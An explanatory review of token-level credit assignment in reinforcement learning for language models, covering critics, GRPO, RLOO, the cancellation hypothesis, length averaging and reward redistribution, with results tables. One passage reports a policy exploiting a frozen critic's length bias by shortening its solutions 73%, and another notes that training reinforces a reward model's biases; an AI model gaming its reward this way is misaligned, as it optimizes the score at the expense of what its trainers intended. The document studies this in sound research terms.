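The extra solutions help with both parts of the critic's task. Those marked correct reveal the answer, and together the solutions show what this policy tends to do next and where it goes wrong. Their average score directly estimates the prompt's value. Only the critic receives these solutions, so the policy can still solve problems without them after training.

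Manvi and colleagues tested which information mattered by training one critic with no extra input, one with only the correct answer, and one with the other solutions. The critic with the other solutions had the lowest error throughout training, which fits the argument that a critic needs to predict the policy's behaviour as well as know the answer. Its error fell by about 10% each time the number of solutions doubled.

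A baseline must not depend on the token being judged, so the critic must not have access to the rest of the solution or to its score, which both depend on that token. At worst, the critic could assign the known score to every prefix, and the policy would learn nothing, as happens when a value network has memorized its batch.

Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic to confirm this. Its training error fell to zero, but its estimates did not correlate with those of the in-context critic. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic with no extra information and 0.70 for one with the correct answer. These figures measure agreement with another critic, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with sampled continuations would be.

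The researchers made that comparison too, for nine evenly spaced prefixes in each of 16 solutions. The table gives the average error in each third of a solution.

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Other solutions and their scores | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The new critic cut the error by more than half in every part of the text. The test was small, and the "true" values were noisy because each came from only eight continuations. The ordinary critic was worst in the middle and best at the end, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their network got worse toward the end. The two networks came from different models and training procedures, so there may be no general rule about where critics fail.

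Manvi and colleagues also show how the new critic's values change within individual solutions. In a trigonometry problem, the value drops where the policy writes that cos β − sin β equals 1/2, when it should equal 0. In another solution, the value rises after the policy replaces the answer 1 with 1/2. Because the second solution's final answer was right, uniform credit would reward its mistake and its correction equally.

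### What the better critic did for training

The more important test was whether these values would improve the policy. Manvi and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 new solutions using PPO, with either an ordinary critic or the in-context one, each at two settings of λ. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.48 | 45.55 | 72.35 | 80.89 |
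| GRPO | 18.96 | 58.05 | 79.60 | 84.95 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 55.08 | 78.90 | 83.76 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 57.42 | 79.75 | 83.53 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 47.81 | 71.50 | 80.38 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 70.31 | 84.65 | 86.85 |

At λ = 0, training relies entirely on the critic's estimates. With the ordinary critic, this setting gave almost no improvement on AIME 2025 and left the model slightly worse than before on MATH-500 and GSM8K. With the in-context critic, it gave the best result on all four tests. Because the two runs differed only in the critic, this is strong evidence that accurate token-level values can improve training.

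At λ = 0.99, the better critic made little difference. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to a high λ relying mainly on the final score. That explanation fits short texts, but their solutions could be up to 32,000 tokens long. With λ at 0.99, a token's credit depends mostly on the next 100 or so tokens, so the final score hardly affects most of a long solution. Each token also gets credit for whatever happens shortly after it, which may have hidden the better critic's advantage.

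The comparison with GRPO is less even. PPO trained on one solution to each of 1,024 problems, while GRPO needs several solutions per problem, so the same budget of solutions covered fewer problems. The in-context critic also had other scored solutions to the same problems, outside this budget, and the researchers had already trained it on a large set of earlier solutions. Training the policy on the successful solutions in that set gave only 13.02% on AIME 2025, so access to more data doesn't by itself explain the result.

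Manvi and colleagues used only one small model and only mathematics problems with right or wrong answers. They calculated the values once, with a fixed critic, and trained the policy on the stored values. In a longer run the policy would change, so the critic would need new example solutions and perhaps more training. The critic also needs enough memory to process many long solutions at once.

### Values without a trained critic

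In *OPPO*, Li and colleagues estimate values without a trained critic or extra continuations. They start from the share of right answers among eight solutions to a problem, adjusted slightly toward one half. A language model then calculates the probability of each token in a solution twice, once with the correct answer added to the prompt and once without it. If adding the answer makes a token more probable, they treat the token as evidence that the solution will succeed.

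The method updates its estimate with Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of success by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the estimate is 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1. A token that is twice as probable when the model has the answer then raises the odds to 2 to 1 and the estimate to 0.67, so its advantage is +0.17. If the estimate were already 0.95, the same token would raise it only to 0.97. Tokens therefore get the most credit while the outcome is still uncertain.

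This calculation is approximate because Bayes' rule requires the token's probability in solutions that will fail, while OPPO uses its probability across all solutions, including successful ones. In practice, the sign of the resulting signal was unreliable. A token in a failed solution can look like progress because it is associated with the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the size of each token's signal, take the sign from the final score, and finally normalize the signals across the group.

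With this correction, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 49.5% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 43.0% without it and 46.4% with GRPO. The gain over GRPO was largest for long solutions. On MATH-500, OPPO beat GRPO by less than one point for solutions of up to 256 tokens and by almost 11 points for those longer than 1,024. Using a 32-billion-parameter model's probabilities raised the AIME 2024 result to 51.3%, though some of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of mathematics.

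OPPO's estimates were thus useful for deciding how much each token should count, but not whether it helped or hurt. In-context value learning could use its estimates for both. At λ = 0, it could penalize a mistake even in a solution that ended with the right answer.

### Giving up on token-level values, or using them as a reward

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, responded to inaccurate critics by removing the token-level estimates. They plotted a critic's values along right and wrong solutions and found that the two separated only near the end. They call this the tail effect and attribute it to overfitting, saying the critic relies on cues close to the final answer. With λ = 1, as in their experiments, an error in the middle of a solution is therefore penalized no more than the sound steps around it. Near the end of a right solution, the signal fades because the critic already predicts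 success.

Late separation can be correct if the policy often corrects itself, because the outcome may then remain open until near the end. Sampling continuations from the middle of a solution would show whether the critic was wrong. Manvi and colleagues found that their ordinary critic had a large error in the middle of solutions, which suggests that critics can be wrong there, though that was with a different model.

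SPPO's critic estimates only the value of the prompt, and every token gets the final score minus that value. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Before this training | PPO | GRPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 44.96 | 44.06 | 47.08 | 48.06 |
| 7 billion parameters | 52.49 | 56.44 | 57.44 | 58.11 |

PPO with token-level values did worst of the three methods for both models, and the smaller model ended up slightly worse than before training. SPPO's simpler critic could also be much smaller than the policy. Training with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's average to 58.56%.

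These results show that a token-level critic can be worse than none, but they don't test accurate token-level values. They also conflict with the VinePPO experiments, in which ordinary PPO beat GRPO. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues trained models that write long chains of reasoning, while the solutions in the VinePPO experiments had at most 1,024 tokens.

How training uses the critic may also matter. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues found that PPO became unstable on long solutions when they made 2 to 16 updates from each batch, but stayed stable for hundreds of steps with a single update from the whole batch. They conclude that the multiple updates, not the critic, caused the instability.

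The researchers then froze a critic after 800 steps of ordinary PPO and used its value at the end of each solution as the reward, in place of an answer checker. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower values, so the policy learned to exploit the raw value by writing less. Its solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The researchers stopped this by correcting the values for length and converting them to a reward of 0 or 1.

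After 300 steps with the corrected reward, average accuracy on four tests was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the answer checker. Both runs started from a policy that scored 40.0%, so they gained only 1.1 and 1.8 points. Each step took 28% less time than in ordinary PPO because the critic no longer needed training. The experiment shows that a critic can recognize a right solution once it is nearly complete. It provides little evidence about token-level credit, because λ was 1 and the critic was poor at comparing the early parts of different attempts at the same problem.

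### How far the results apply to summaries

In all these language-model experiments, a program could check the final answer. A summary has no single correct answer, and a reward model scores it. According to Zhang's survey, the quality of PPO's token-level baselines in this setting is still debated, so the error rates from mathematics are not a reliable guide to a value network's errors on summaries.

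A summary critic may do better because the facts it needs are in the post, so it doesn't have to solve a difficult problem. It can also start from a reward model that already checks summaries against posts. A wrong day or name is often a mistake as soon as it appears, and with a limit of 48 tokens the policy has little room to correct it, so the value should drop at the wrong word. In a long solution, the effect of an error may depend on whether the policy corrects it thousands of tokens later.

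Other features make the task harder. A mathematics solution is either right or wrong, but a summary's score combines accuracy, coverage and style, so many tokens may each have a small effect, and small effects are harder to detect than one decisive step. OPPO also adds the correct answer to its prompt, and a summary has no obvious equivalent.

Monte Carlo estimates would be practical for summaries, though still noisy. Sampling nine continuations after each of the first 47 tokens of a 48-token summary would take about 10,000 tokens and 423 scores from the reward model. In the meeting example, the value before the day is 0.6, and nine continuations estimate it with a standard deviation of 0.16. A word's advantage is estimated as the difference between two such values, so the estimate for a harmless word such as "is" would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.23. That is about half the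 noise from using the final score minus a perfect baseline. "Friday", with an advantage of −0.5, would usually stand out. Reducing the noise on "is" to 0.05 would take about 190 continuations per prefix.

In-context value learning could also work for summaries, since the policy can write many summaries of the same post and the reward model can score them all. Its formulas allow graded scores by dividing the range of scores into bins, but Manvi and colleagues tested it only on answers scored as right or wrong.

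Even a perfect value function would predict the reward model's score, not the summary's quality. If the reward model scores long summaries too highly, tokens that make a summary longer will have positive advantages, and training with a more accurate critic will reinforce them more consistently.

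## Giving every token the same credit, and why it works

The two best-known critic-free methods, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), give every token in a text the same advantage. They compute it by comparing the text's score with the scores of other texts generated for the same prompt.

RLOO subtracts the average score of the other texts in the group. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the text itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

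Â = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the policy summarizes the post about the meeting four times. Three summaries read "The meeting is on Monday." and score 1, and one reads "The meeting is on Friday." and scores 0. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other three summaries from each summary's score. That average is 0.67 for each "Monday" summary, which gives an advantage of +0.33, and 1 for the "Friday" summary, which gives −1. GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores, 0.75, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.43, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Under GRPO, all seven tokens of the "Friday" summary receive −1.73, including "The".

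Lambert explains that leaving out a text's own score keeps RLOO's gradient unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on the text being scored. Including that score, as GRPO does, only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 3/4 in a group of four. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which matters more because it differs between prompts. In a group of 16, a single successful text gets an advantage of +3.87, while eight successful texts get +1 each. Prompts with rare successes or rare failures therefore get more weight than they would if the policy maximized its average score.

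*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save the memory and computation that a value network needs. The group average replaces the network's estimate of the prompt's value, but it doesn't change as the text unfolds. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that in a very large group, a text's advantage before the division is the sum of the changes in value along the text. For the "Friday" summary, an exact value function would assign −0.5 to "Friday" and −0.1 to the end-of-text token, while uniform credit assigns the total of −0.6 to each of the seven tokens. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as assigning credit between texts but not within a text.

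### Why one score is enough on average

One argument for uniform credit is that the whole text can count as a single action. *Back to Basics* (2024) pointed out that people score only complete texts, and concluded that modelling unfinished ones adds complexity for no benefit. In its experiments with human preferences, plain REINFORCE had a win rate 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's, and RLOO did better still. In the later VinePPO experiments on mathematics, however, PPO beat RLOO.

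*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a text earns its score gradually. In a summary, for example, a reader can tell whether the day is right as soon as it is named, so the true reward should arguably arrive with that word. The paper's Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem assumes that every token has a true reward, that nobody knows these rewards, and that they add up to the score of the whole text. The score alone then gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient that the true rewards would give.

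The proof uses the earlier result that a baseline doesn't change the average update. If the reward for each token is known, the right weight for a token is its return, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. The score of the whole text equals this return plus the rewards earned before the token. Those earlier rewards depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline.

Suppose a summary earns 0.5 for naming the sender correctly, then 0.5 for the right day or −1 for the wrong one. The return from the choice of day onward is 0.5 or −1, and the score for the whole summary is 1 or −0.5. On both measures, the right day is better by 1.5.

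The theorem doesn't identify the true token rewards, because any two sets of rewards that give every text the same total produce the same average update. The theorem also depends on the score being complete, since averaging can't reveal a fault that the reward model's score doesn't reflect.

The theorem also does not remove the noise. Strictly, a token's weight should be the average score over many continuations from that token. GRPO and RLOO instead use the score of the one sampled text that contains the token, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces "an apparent margin of error". *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* separates a token's weight into its own contribution to the score and the contributions of all the other tokens. If a text has 100 tokens whose contributions are independent and equally variable, the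 other tokens' part is about ten times as large as the token's own.

If the reward for each token were known, a token's weight could leave out the rewards earned before it, which would reduce this noise. According to Jang, AI labs use a single final score because rewards for individual tokens are hard to specify and often wrong.

Despite their paper's title, He et al. expect token-level baselines to help in reasoning tasks, because one group average can't fit both good and bad prefixes. Their proposed method, TRePO, samples extra continuations at selected positions, much as VinePPO does, and interpolates between those positions. They also predict that PPO could outperform GRPO and RLOO if its value network starts out well trained.

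### Half the tokens move against their advantage

Uniform credit is noisy, yet it trains reasoning models surprisingly well. Cheng and colleagues try to explain this with their cancellation hypothesis. They recorded the probability of every token in a batch of mathematical solutions before and after one GRPO update.

Nearly half of the tokens became less likely when their text's advantage was positive, or more likely when it was negative. Successful and failed solutions had similar shares of tokens that became more likely and less likely, and the changes were similar in size. The pattern appeared in all three models tested. It largely disappeared when the researchers trained only on successful solutions, so it must come from some interaction between successes and failures.

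The four summaries of the meeting post show the simplest form of this interaction. Every token receives its summary's advantage, which is 0.58 for the three successful summaries and −1.73 for the failed one. Each word of "The meeting is on" follows the same prefix in all four, so the direct pushes on it add up to 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. "Monday" appears only in the successful summaries and "Friday" only in the failed one, so the pushes on those words don't cancel, and the combined update changes only the choice of day.

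Real texts soon diverge, so the same word follows different prefixes. Whether the upward and downward updates to its probability still cancel depends on how much an update after one prefix also changes the word's probability after others.

### How an update to one token moves another

For a small update, the change in the log-probability of token j is approximately

Δ log πⱼ ≈ (η/N) [ Aⱼ |gⱼ|² + Σ Aₖ (gⱼ · gₖ) ]

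where η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch, Aₖ is the advantage that token k takes from its text, and gₖ is the gradient of its log-probability. The sum runs over all the other tokens in the batch.

The first term in the brackets is the token's effect on its own probability, which always has the same sign as its advantage. The sum is the effect of the other tokens. The dot product gⱼ · gₖ is large and positive when the parameter change that makes token k more likely also makes token j more likely. With thousands of other tokens in a batch, the sum can outweigh the first term and move the token's probability in the opposite direction from its own advantage.

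To find out which tokens affect each other most, Cheng and colleagues look only at the model's output layer. This layer takes a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the prefix, and turns it into a score for every possible next token. For this layer, the dot product splits into two factors:

gⱼ · gₖ ≈ (hⱼ · hₖ)(eⱼ · eₖ)

The first factor measures how similar the two hidden states are. In the second, e is the prediction error, a list with one entry per vocabulary item: 1 minus the predicted probability for the token that was written, and minus the predicted probability for every other token. When both positions contain the same token, the second factor is about

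(1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ)

where pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities the policy gave that token in the two places. (The exact value also includes a positive term for any overlap between the other predictions, which is usually small.)

The factor is 0.64 if both probabilities are 0.2, but only 0.0004 if both are 0.98. A confident prediction has almost no error to correct, so it has little effect on other predictions and is little affected by them. The factor is usually small for two different tokens, because their errors have their large entries in different places. An exception is a pair of tokens that are alternatives for the same position. With the probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 from the meeting example, the factor for "Monday" and "Friday" is −0.47, so a penalty on "Friday" makes "Monday" more likely.

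The coupling is therefore strongest between uses of the same token where the policy was unsure what to write. For example, each such use of "the" affects the others in the batch, including those in texts with the opposite advantage.

The researchers tested the formula by removing selected tokens from an update and checking how another token's probability changed. Randomly chosen tokens had raised that probability about 50% of the time, as expected by chance, while low-confidence copies of the same token had raised it 75% of the time. The effect was weaker for tokens that met only one of the two conditions, being a copy or having low confidence. The researchers used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimizer, because Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients and would have hidden the differences between tokens. The output layer also only partly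 predicts how the whole model behaves, since updating it alone moved a token's probability in the same direction as a full update about 70% of the time.

### What is left after the cancelling

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. If mᵢ measures how strongly text i pushes the model in a particular direction, for example toward using a certain word, the combined push is

Σ Aᵢ mᵢ = Σ Aᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)

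where m̄ is the group's average. Anything equally common in good and bad texts drops out, and anything more common in good ones gets reinforced. Suppose two texts have an advantage of +1 and two have −1. If each text uses "the" three times in similar contexts, the total is 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0. If only the two good texts mention a refund, the total for "refund" is +2.

The filter relies on correlation, so in a small group a word can get the wrong credit by chance. If "basically" appears in one good text and both bad ones, its total is −1, and the update makes the word less likely even if it did no harm.

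Cheng and colleagues checked which kinds of words the filter favours. Starting from the same saved model and batch of solutions, they made one update with GRPO and another with only the successful solutions, then sorted the tokens by part of speech. Training on successes alone mostly boosted template tokens, which are symbols and grammatical words such as "the". GRPO shifted the boost toward nouns, verbs, and conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. The paper's key lists conjunctions both as template tokens and as a separate class, so the line between the two groups is unclear.

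Successful solutions contain many determiners, such as "the", so rewarding only successes makes determiners more likely. Penalizing failed texts removes most of that undeserved credit.

To check whether the remaining updates favor useful tokens, the researchers compared the success rate of 256 continuations starting just after each sampled token with that of 256 starting just before it. Continuations that start before the token sometimes choose it again, so the researchers divided the difference by one minus the token's probability to estimate the token's value. On average, tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher values than those it had made less likely, in both successful and failed solutions. The gap grew when the researchers sampled more solutions per problem or used larger batches.

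However, the gap is small enough that the paper plots it in thousandths, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. If a problem is solved half the time, the difference between two averages of 256 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap, so the result holds for averages over many tokens but not for single ones. An unbiased gradient should also produce roughly this result, whatever the mechanism. Changing which texts share an update gives better evidence for cancellation.

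The researchers tried keeping all solutions to a problem in the same update instead of splitting each batch at random. They also tried balancing each update by collecting solutions until both successes and failures were well represented, then discarding the surplus. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Problems kept together | Balanced scores | Both |
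|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Both changes helped every model, and neither gave the algorithm any information about individual tokens. The 7.2-point gain on the first model came partly from better stability, because ordinary GRPO collapsed during that run. The other two models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points, but both did slightly worse on one test, AIME 2025. Balancing discards some solutions, so each update may need more sampling. All the experiments used mathematics problems with right or wrong answers.

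### Hidden credit in the backward pass

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) look for the hidden credit inside the network. In a transformer, attention lets each position use the internal states computed for earlier positions. To calculate an update, the training software works backwards through these computations (the backward pass), so the loss for a late token also changes how the model processes the tokens before it.

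They describe the signal that reaches position t as

cₜ = A ∂ log π(yₜ | sₜ)/∂hₜ + Jₜᵀ cₜ₊₁

where hₜ is the hidden state, A is the text's advantage and Jₜ describes how a change in the state at t affects the next state. The advantage is the same at every position, but the signal is not, because it also depends on how later tokens made use of the state.

The researchers compare this signal with the value gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the expected return most. If a model generated text through a smooth process from start to finish, the two would be equal on average. Choosing a token is not smooth, however. A slight change in the hidden state usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally switches it to another, and the backward pass can't follow that route. The paper bounds the missing part by

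C √( H / log |V| )

where H is the entropy at that position, |V| is the vocabulary size and C is a constant. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the square root is 0.03 at an entropy of 0.01 and 0.24 at an entropy of 0.69, an even choice between two tokens. Since language models are nearly certain of most tokens, the researchers argue that most of the signal gets through.

The missing part is largest where the policy was unsure of the next token, which is usually where credit matters most. The derivation also needs correcting, because it follows the signal between final-layer states, while in a standard transformer later positions use only the lower layers of earlier ones. And for a single text, the backward pass still starts from one score. It can spread that score through the network in a structured way, but it can't identify which token caused a failure. Identifying that token still requires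 comparing many texts.

The experiments provide little evidence about long texts, because each answer was a single token, which leaves hardly any credit to divide. Asadulaev and colleagues took checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model from different stages of its training and taught each one to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from the prompt. The reward was the probability of the right label. The researchers call this set-up "partially toy-like". They predicted each checkpoint's improvement from the strength of its value-gradient signal and from its headroom, meaning how much reward it could gain by producing its better existing outputs more often. The rank correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.60. Combining this prediction with the checkpoint's starting reward gave a correlation of 0.73 with its final reward.

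The two hypotheses are compatible but lead to different predictions. If uniform credit works because of cancellation, the results should depend on whether good and bad texts for the same prompt share an update, and the useful interactions should be between uncertain tokens. Under the value-gradient hypothesis, the quality of the signal depends on the model's attention and certainty, and there is no particular reason why batching should matter. Batching did matter in mathematics training. No comparable experiment has yet changed the attention pathway during training on long texts to see whether credit assignment suffers.

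### When nearly every text succeeds or fails

If every text in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A group with a single success or failure provides a signal, but a poor one for credit assignment. With one success among eight texts, the successful text gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update strongly reinforces everything peculiar to the successful text, including its choice of articles and its layout, and the group has no second success to compare it with.

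Cheng and colleagues measured the effect by varying the mix of successes and failures in the groups. As the groups became more one-sided, the difference in value between the tokens that GRPO boosted and those it suppressed shrank. In some cases it became negative, meaning that GRPO raised the probability of tokens that were slightly worse than the ones it lowered.

### When penalties reach correct answers

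The coupling that removes undeserved credit can also spread undeserved blame. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem, kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions, and made one GRPO update per problem, starting from the same model each time. For some problems the correct solutions became barely more likely, and for others they became less likely, even though the update rewarded them. Without the penalties on incorrect solutions, the likelihood of the correct ones usually rose much more, often several times as much.

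The worst cases were problems where a wrong solution was nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The answer is nine, but one solution left out 29 and got eight. Its approach and the primes it listed were correct, and GRPO still penalized them along with the mistake. In another case, the model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

Their analysis identifies the harmful penalties using the two factors in the coupling formula, similar hidden states and similar prediction errors. In the prime-number problem, the most harmful penalties were on words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which the correct solution also needed. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use a search tool. It finds that the harm is greater when the model gave the failed response a low probability and when that response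 closely resembles a correct one.

Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on only the tokens in a wrong solution whose penalties would most hurt the correct solutions in the group. For each token, they calculate how much penalizing it would lower the probability of those correct solutions, and they reduce its penalty if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct solutions influence one another. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

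| Model and training set | GRPO | With selective penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they come from small tests. The largest comes entirely from the AMC test, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, or five more problems out of 40. The same model did slightly worse on MATH-500 and three points worse on Olympiad problems.

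Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.84% when trained only on its successes, with no penalties for failures. That is 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO, even though training only on successes usually raises the probability of the sampled correct solutions much more. So a small rise in that probability doesn't always mean the model is learning poorly. Some of the extra rise presumably goes to wording that good and bad solutions share, as Cheng and colleagues observed when they trained on successes alone.

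### How text length changes the weights

Uniform credit gives every token in a text the same advantage, but the training software still has to combine tokens from texts of different lengths into one update. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each text, then over the texts. The first average divides each token's advantage by the length of its text. If two correct answers each have an advantage of +1 and are 100 and 400 tokens long, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one.

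*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this averaging affects length. Tokens in short answers get a stronger push than tokens in long ones when the answer is correct, and a stronger penalty when it is wrong, so the policy learns to write less from correct answers and more from wrong ones. The paper describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the two tendencies roughly balance, and more serious in a related method called GSPO. The effect can still matter in GRPO when success is correlated with length. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a vision model's shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages early in training, and the averaging pushed the model to report fewer objects.

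The plain policy gradient sums the terms for all tokens without dividing by each text's length, so averaging within each text changes the expected update. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a fixed constant. Another common choice is to average over all the tokens in the group at once, which gives each token the same weight per unit of advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes one training run that drifts toward concise answers and another that drifts toward rambling ones, though the two differ only in the line of code that sets the averaging rule.

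The choice of average also affects whether the pushes on a shared token cancel. Suppose two correct answers are 100 tokens long, two wrong ones are 200 tokens long, and all four begin with "The". If the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, averaging over all tokens makes the pushes on "The" cancel exactly. If we average within each text first, the pushes add up to 2/100 − 2/200 = +0.01 before the final division, so "The" is rewarded because the correct answers were shorter.

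Averaging over all tokens also has a drawback, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues describe in *Balanced Aggregation* (2026). In the same example, the positive weights add up to 200 and the negative ones to 400, so penalties dominate the update. The researchers call this a bias, though the plain policy gradient has the same imbalance because a longer text has more tokens to add up. Their objection is mainly practical. When wrong answers were longer than right ones, the training loss drifted far from zero, and accuracy often fell sharply late in training.

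One proposal is to average over the tokens of the successful texts and the failed texts separately, then weight each average by the number of texts in its set. The table shows percent accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six mathematics and programming tests.

| Model and training set | Within each text first | All tokens at once | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.46 | 33.64 | 34.24 |
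| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.72 | 32.92 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.81 | 43.60 | 46.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.14 | 43.49 | 46.40 |

The balanced rule finished first in three of the four settings, by margins of 0.3 to 2.1 points. Huang and colleagues argue that the better of the two standard rules depends on answer length. Averaging over all tokens suits a model whose answers vary widely in length, because it doesn't underweight the long ones. Averaging within each text first suits a model whose wrong answers are consistently longer than its right ones. Their measurements fit this account. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, while Qwen3-1.7B had the larger length gap between right and wrong answers.

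## Dividing credit without a value function

Uniform credit needs many texts to average out the blame that harmless words receive. A value network takes up memory and often can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Some methods instead use models already involved in training, the reward model and the policy, to estimate credit for each token. One approach splits the final score into a separate reward for each token. Another keeps one advantage for the whole text and multiplies it by a different weight at each token.

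### Paying for changes in the reward model's score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, read the reward model's output at every position instead of only the last. RED is short for reward redistribution. Each token earns the change it makes in that output:

r̃ₜ = R(x, y≤t) − R(x, y<t)

where R is the reward model's output, x is the prompt, y≤t is the text up to and including token t, and y<t is the text before it. The method needs no extra training because the reward model already computes these numbers.

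The changes from token t to the end of the text telescope, so the token's return is

R(x, y) − R(x, y<t)

or the final score minus the score of the prefix. The prefix doesn't depend on the token being judged, so its score acts as a baseline. RED is also reward shaping in the strict sense, with the prefix scores as the potential and zero for a finished text, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

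Like any baseline, the prefix score can add noise if it is far from the policy's expected return. If the reward model scored "The meeting is on" at −1, the next token's weight would be +2 when the summary scores 1 and +1 when it scores 0. The average squared weight would be 2.8, compared with 0.6 if the plain score were the weight.

PPO keeps its value network under RED, but the network learns to predict the final score minus the prefix score. An accurate network would therefore cancel any error in the prefix scores, and the advantages would be the same as without RED, so RED can help PPO only while the network is inaccurate. In effect, RED starts the value estimates at the reward model's prefix scores. In RLOO, RED should make no difference if the software sums each text's rewards, because RED then subtracts the same number, the score of the prompt alone, from every total in the group.

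Li and colleagues tested the method on question answering (the Nectar dataset) and on the Reddit summaries. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with Attention Based Credit (ABC), Chan and colleagues' method, which divides the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention. The table gives the average reward-model score, followed by the percentage of answers GPT-4 rated above those of the supervised starting model minus the percentage it rated below them.

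| Task and model | Score, PPO | Score, ABC | Score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA 7B | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 8B | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.155 | – | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Reddit, LLaMA 7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Reddit, LLaMA3 8B | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
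| Reddit, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.623 | – | 1.668 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED had the highest reward-model score in all six settings. The margin in GPT-4's judgments rose clearly in three of them and hardly changed in the other three, so a higher score didn't always mean that a separate judge preferred the answers. ABC scored below ordinary PPO in all four settings where the researchers tried it.

They also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the total noise at the last token. Training still worked better than with the single final reward, even when the noise was as large as the variation in the token rewards. By the baseline argument, such noise should do limited harm, because the part that enters a token's return comes from earlier positions and doesn't depend on which token is chosen.

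A more recent comparison is much less favourable to RED. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model once with RED and once with GRPO, from the same starting point. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, RED reached 13.2% and GRPO 37.4%.

### Scoring an unfinished text

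One possible reason for such failures is that a reward model learns only from finished texts. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give any score to a prefix, because the training loss compares only the scores of complete texts. A reward model could output 0 at every position before the last and still fit the human comparisons perfectly. RED would then assign the whole reward to the last token, where it was originally.

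Real reward models do output numbers at those positions, but in the reproduction of OpenAI's pipeline these numbers were almost always negative, whatever the final score.

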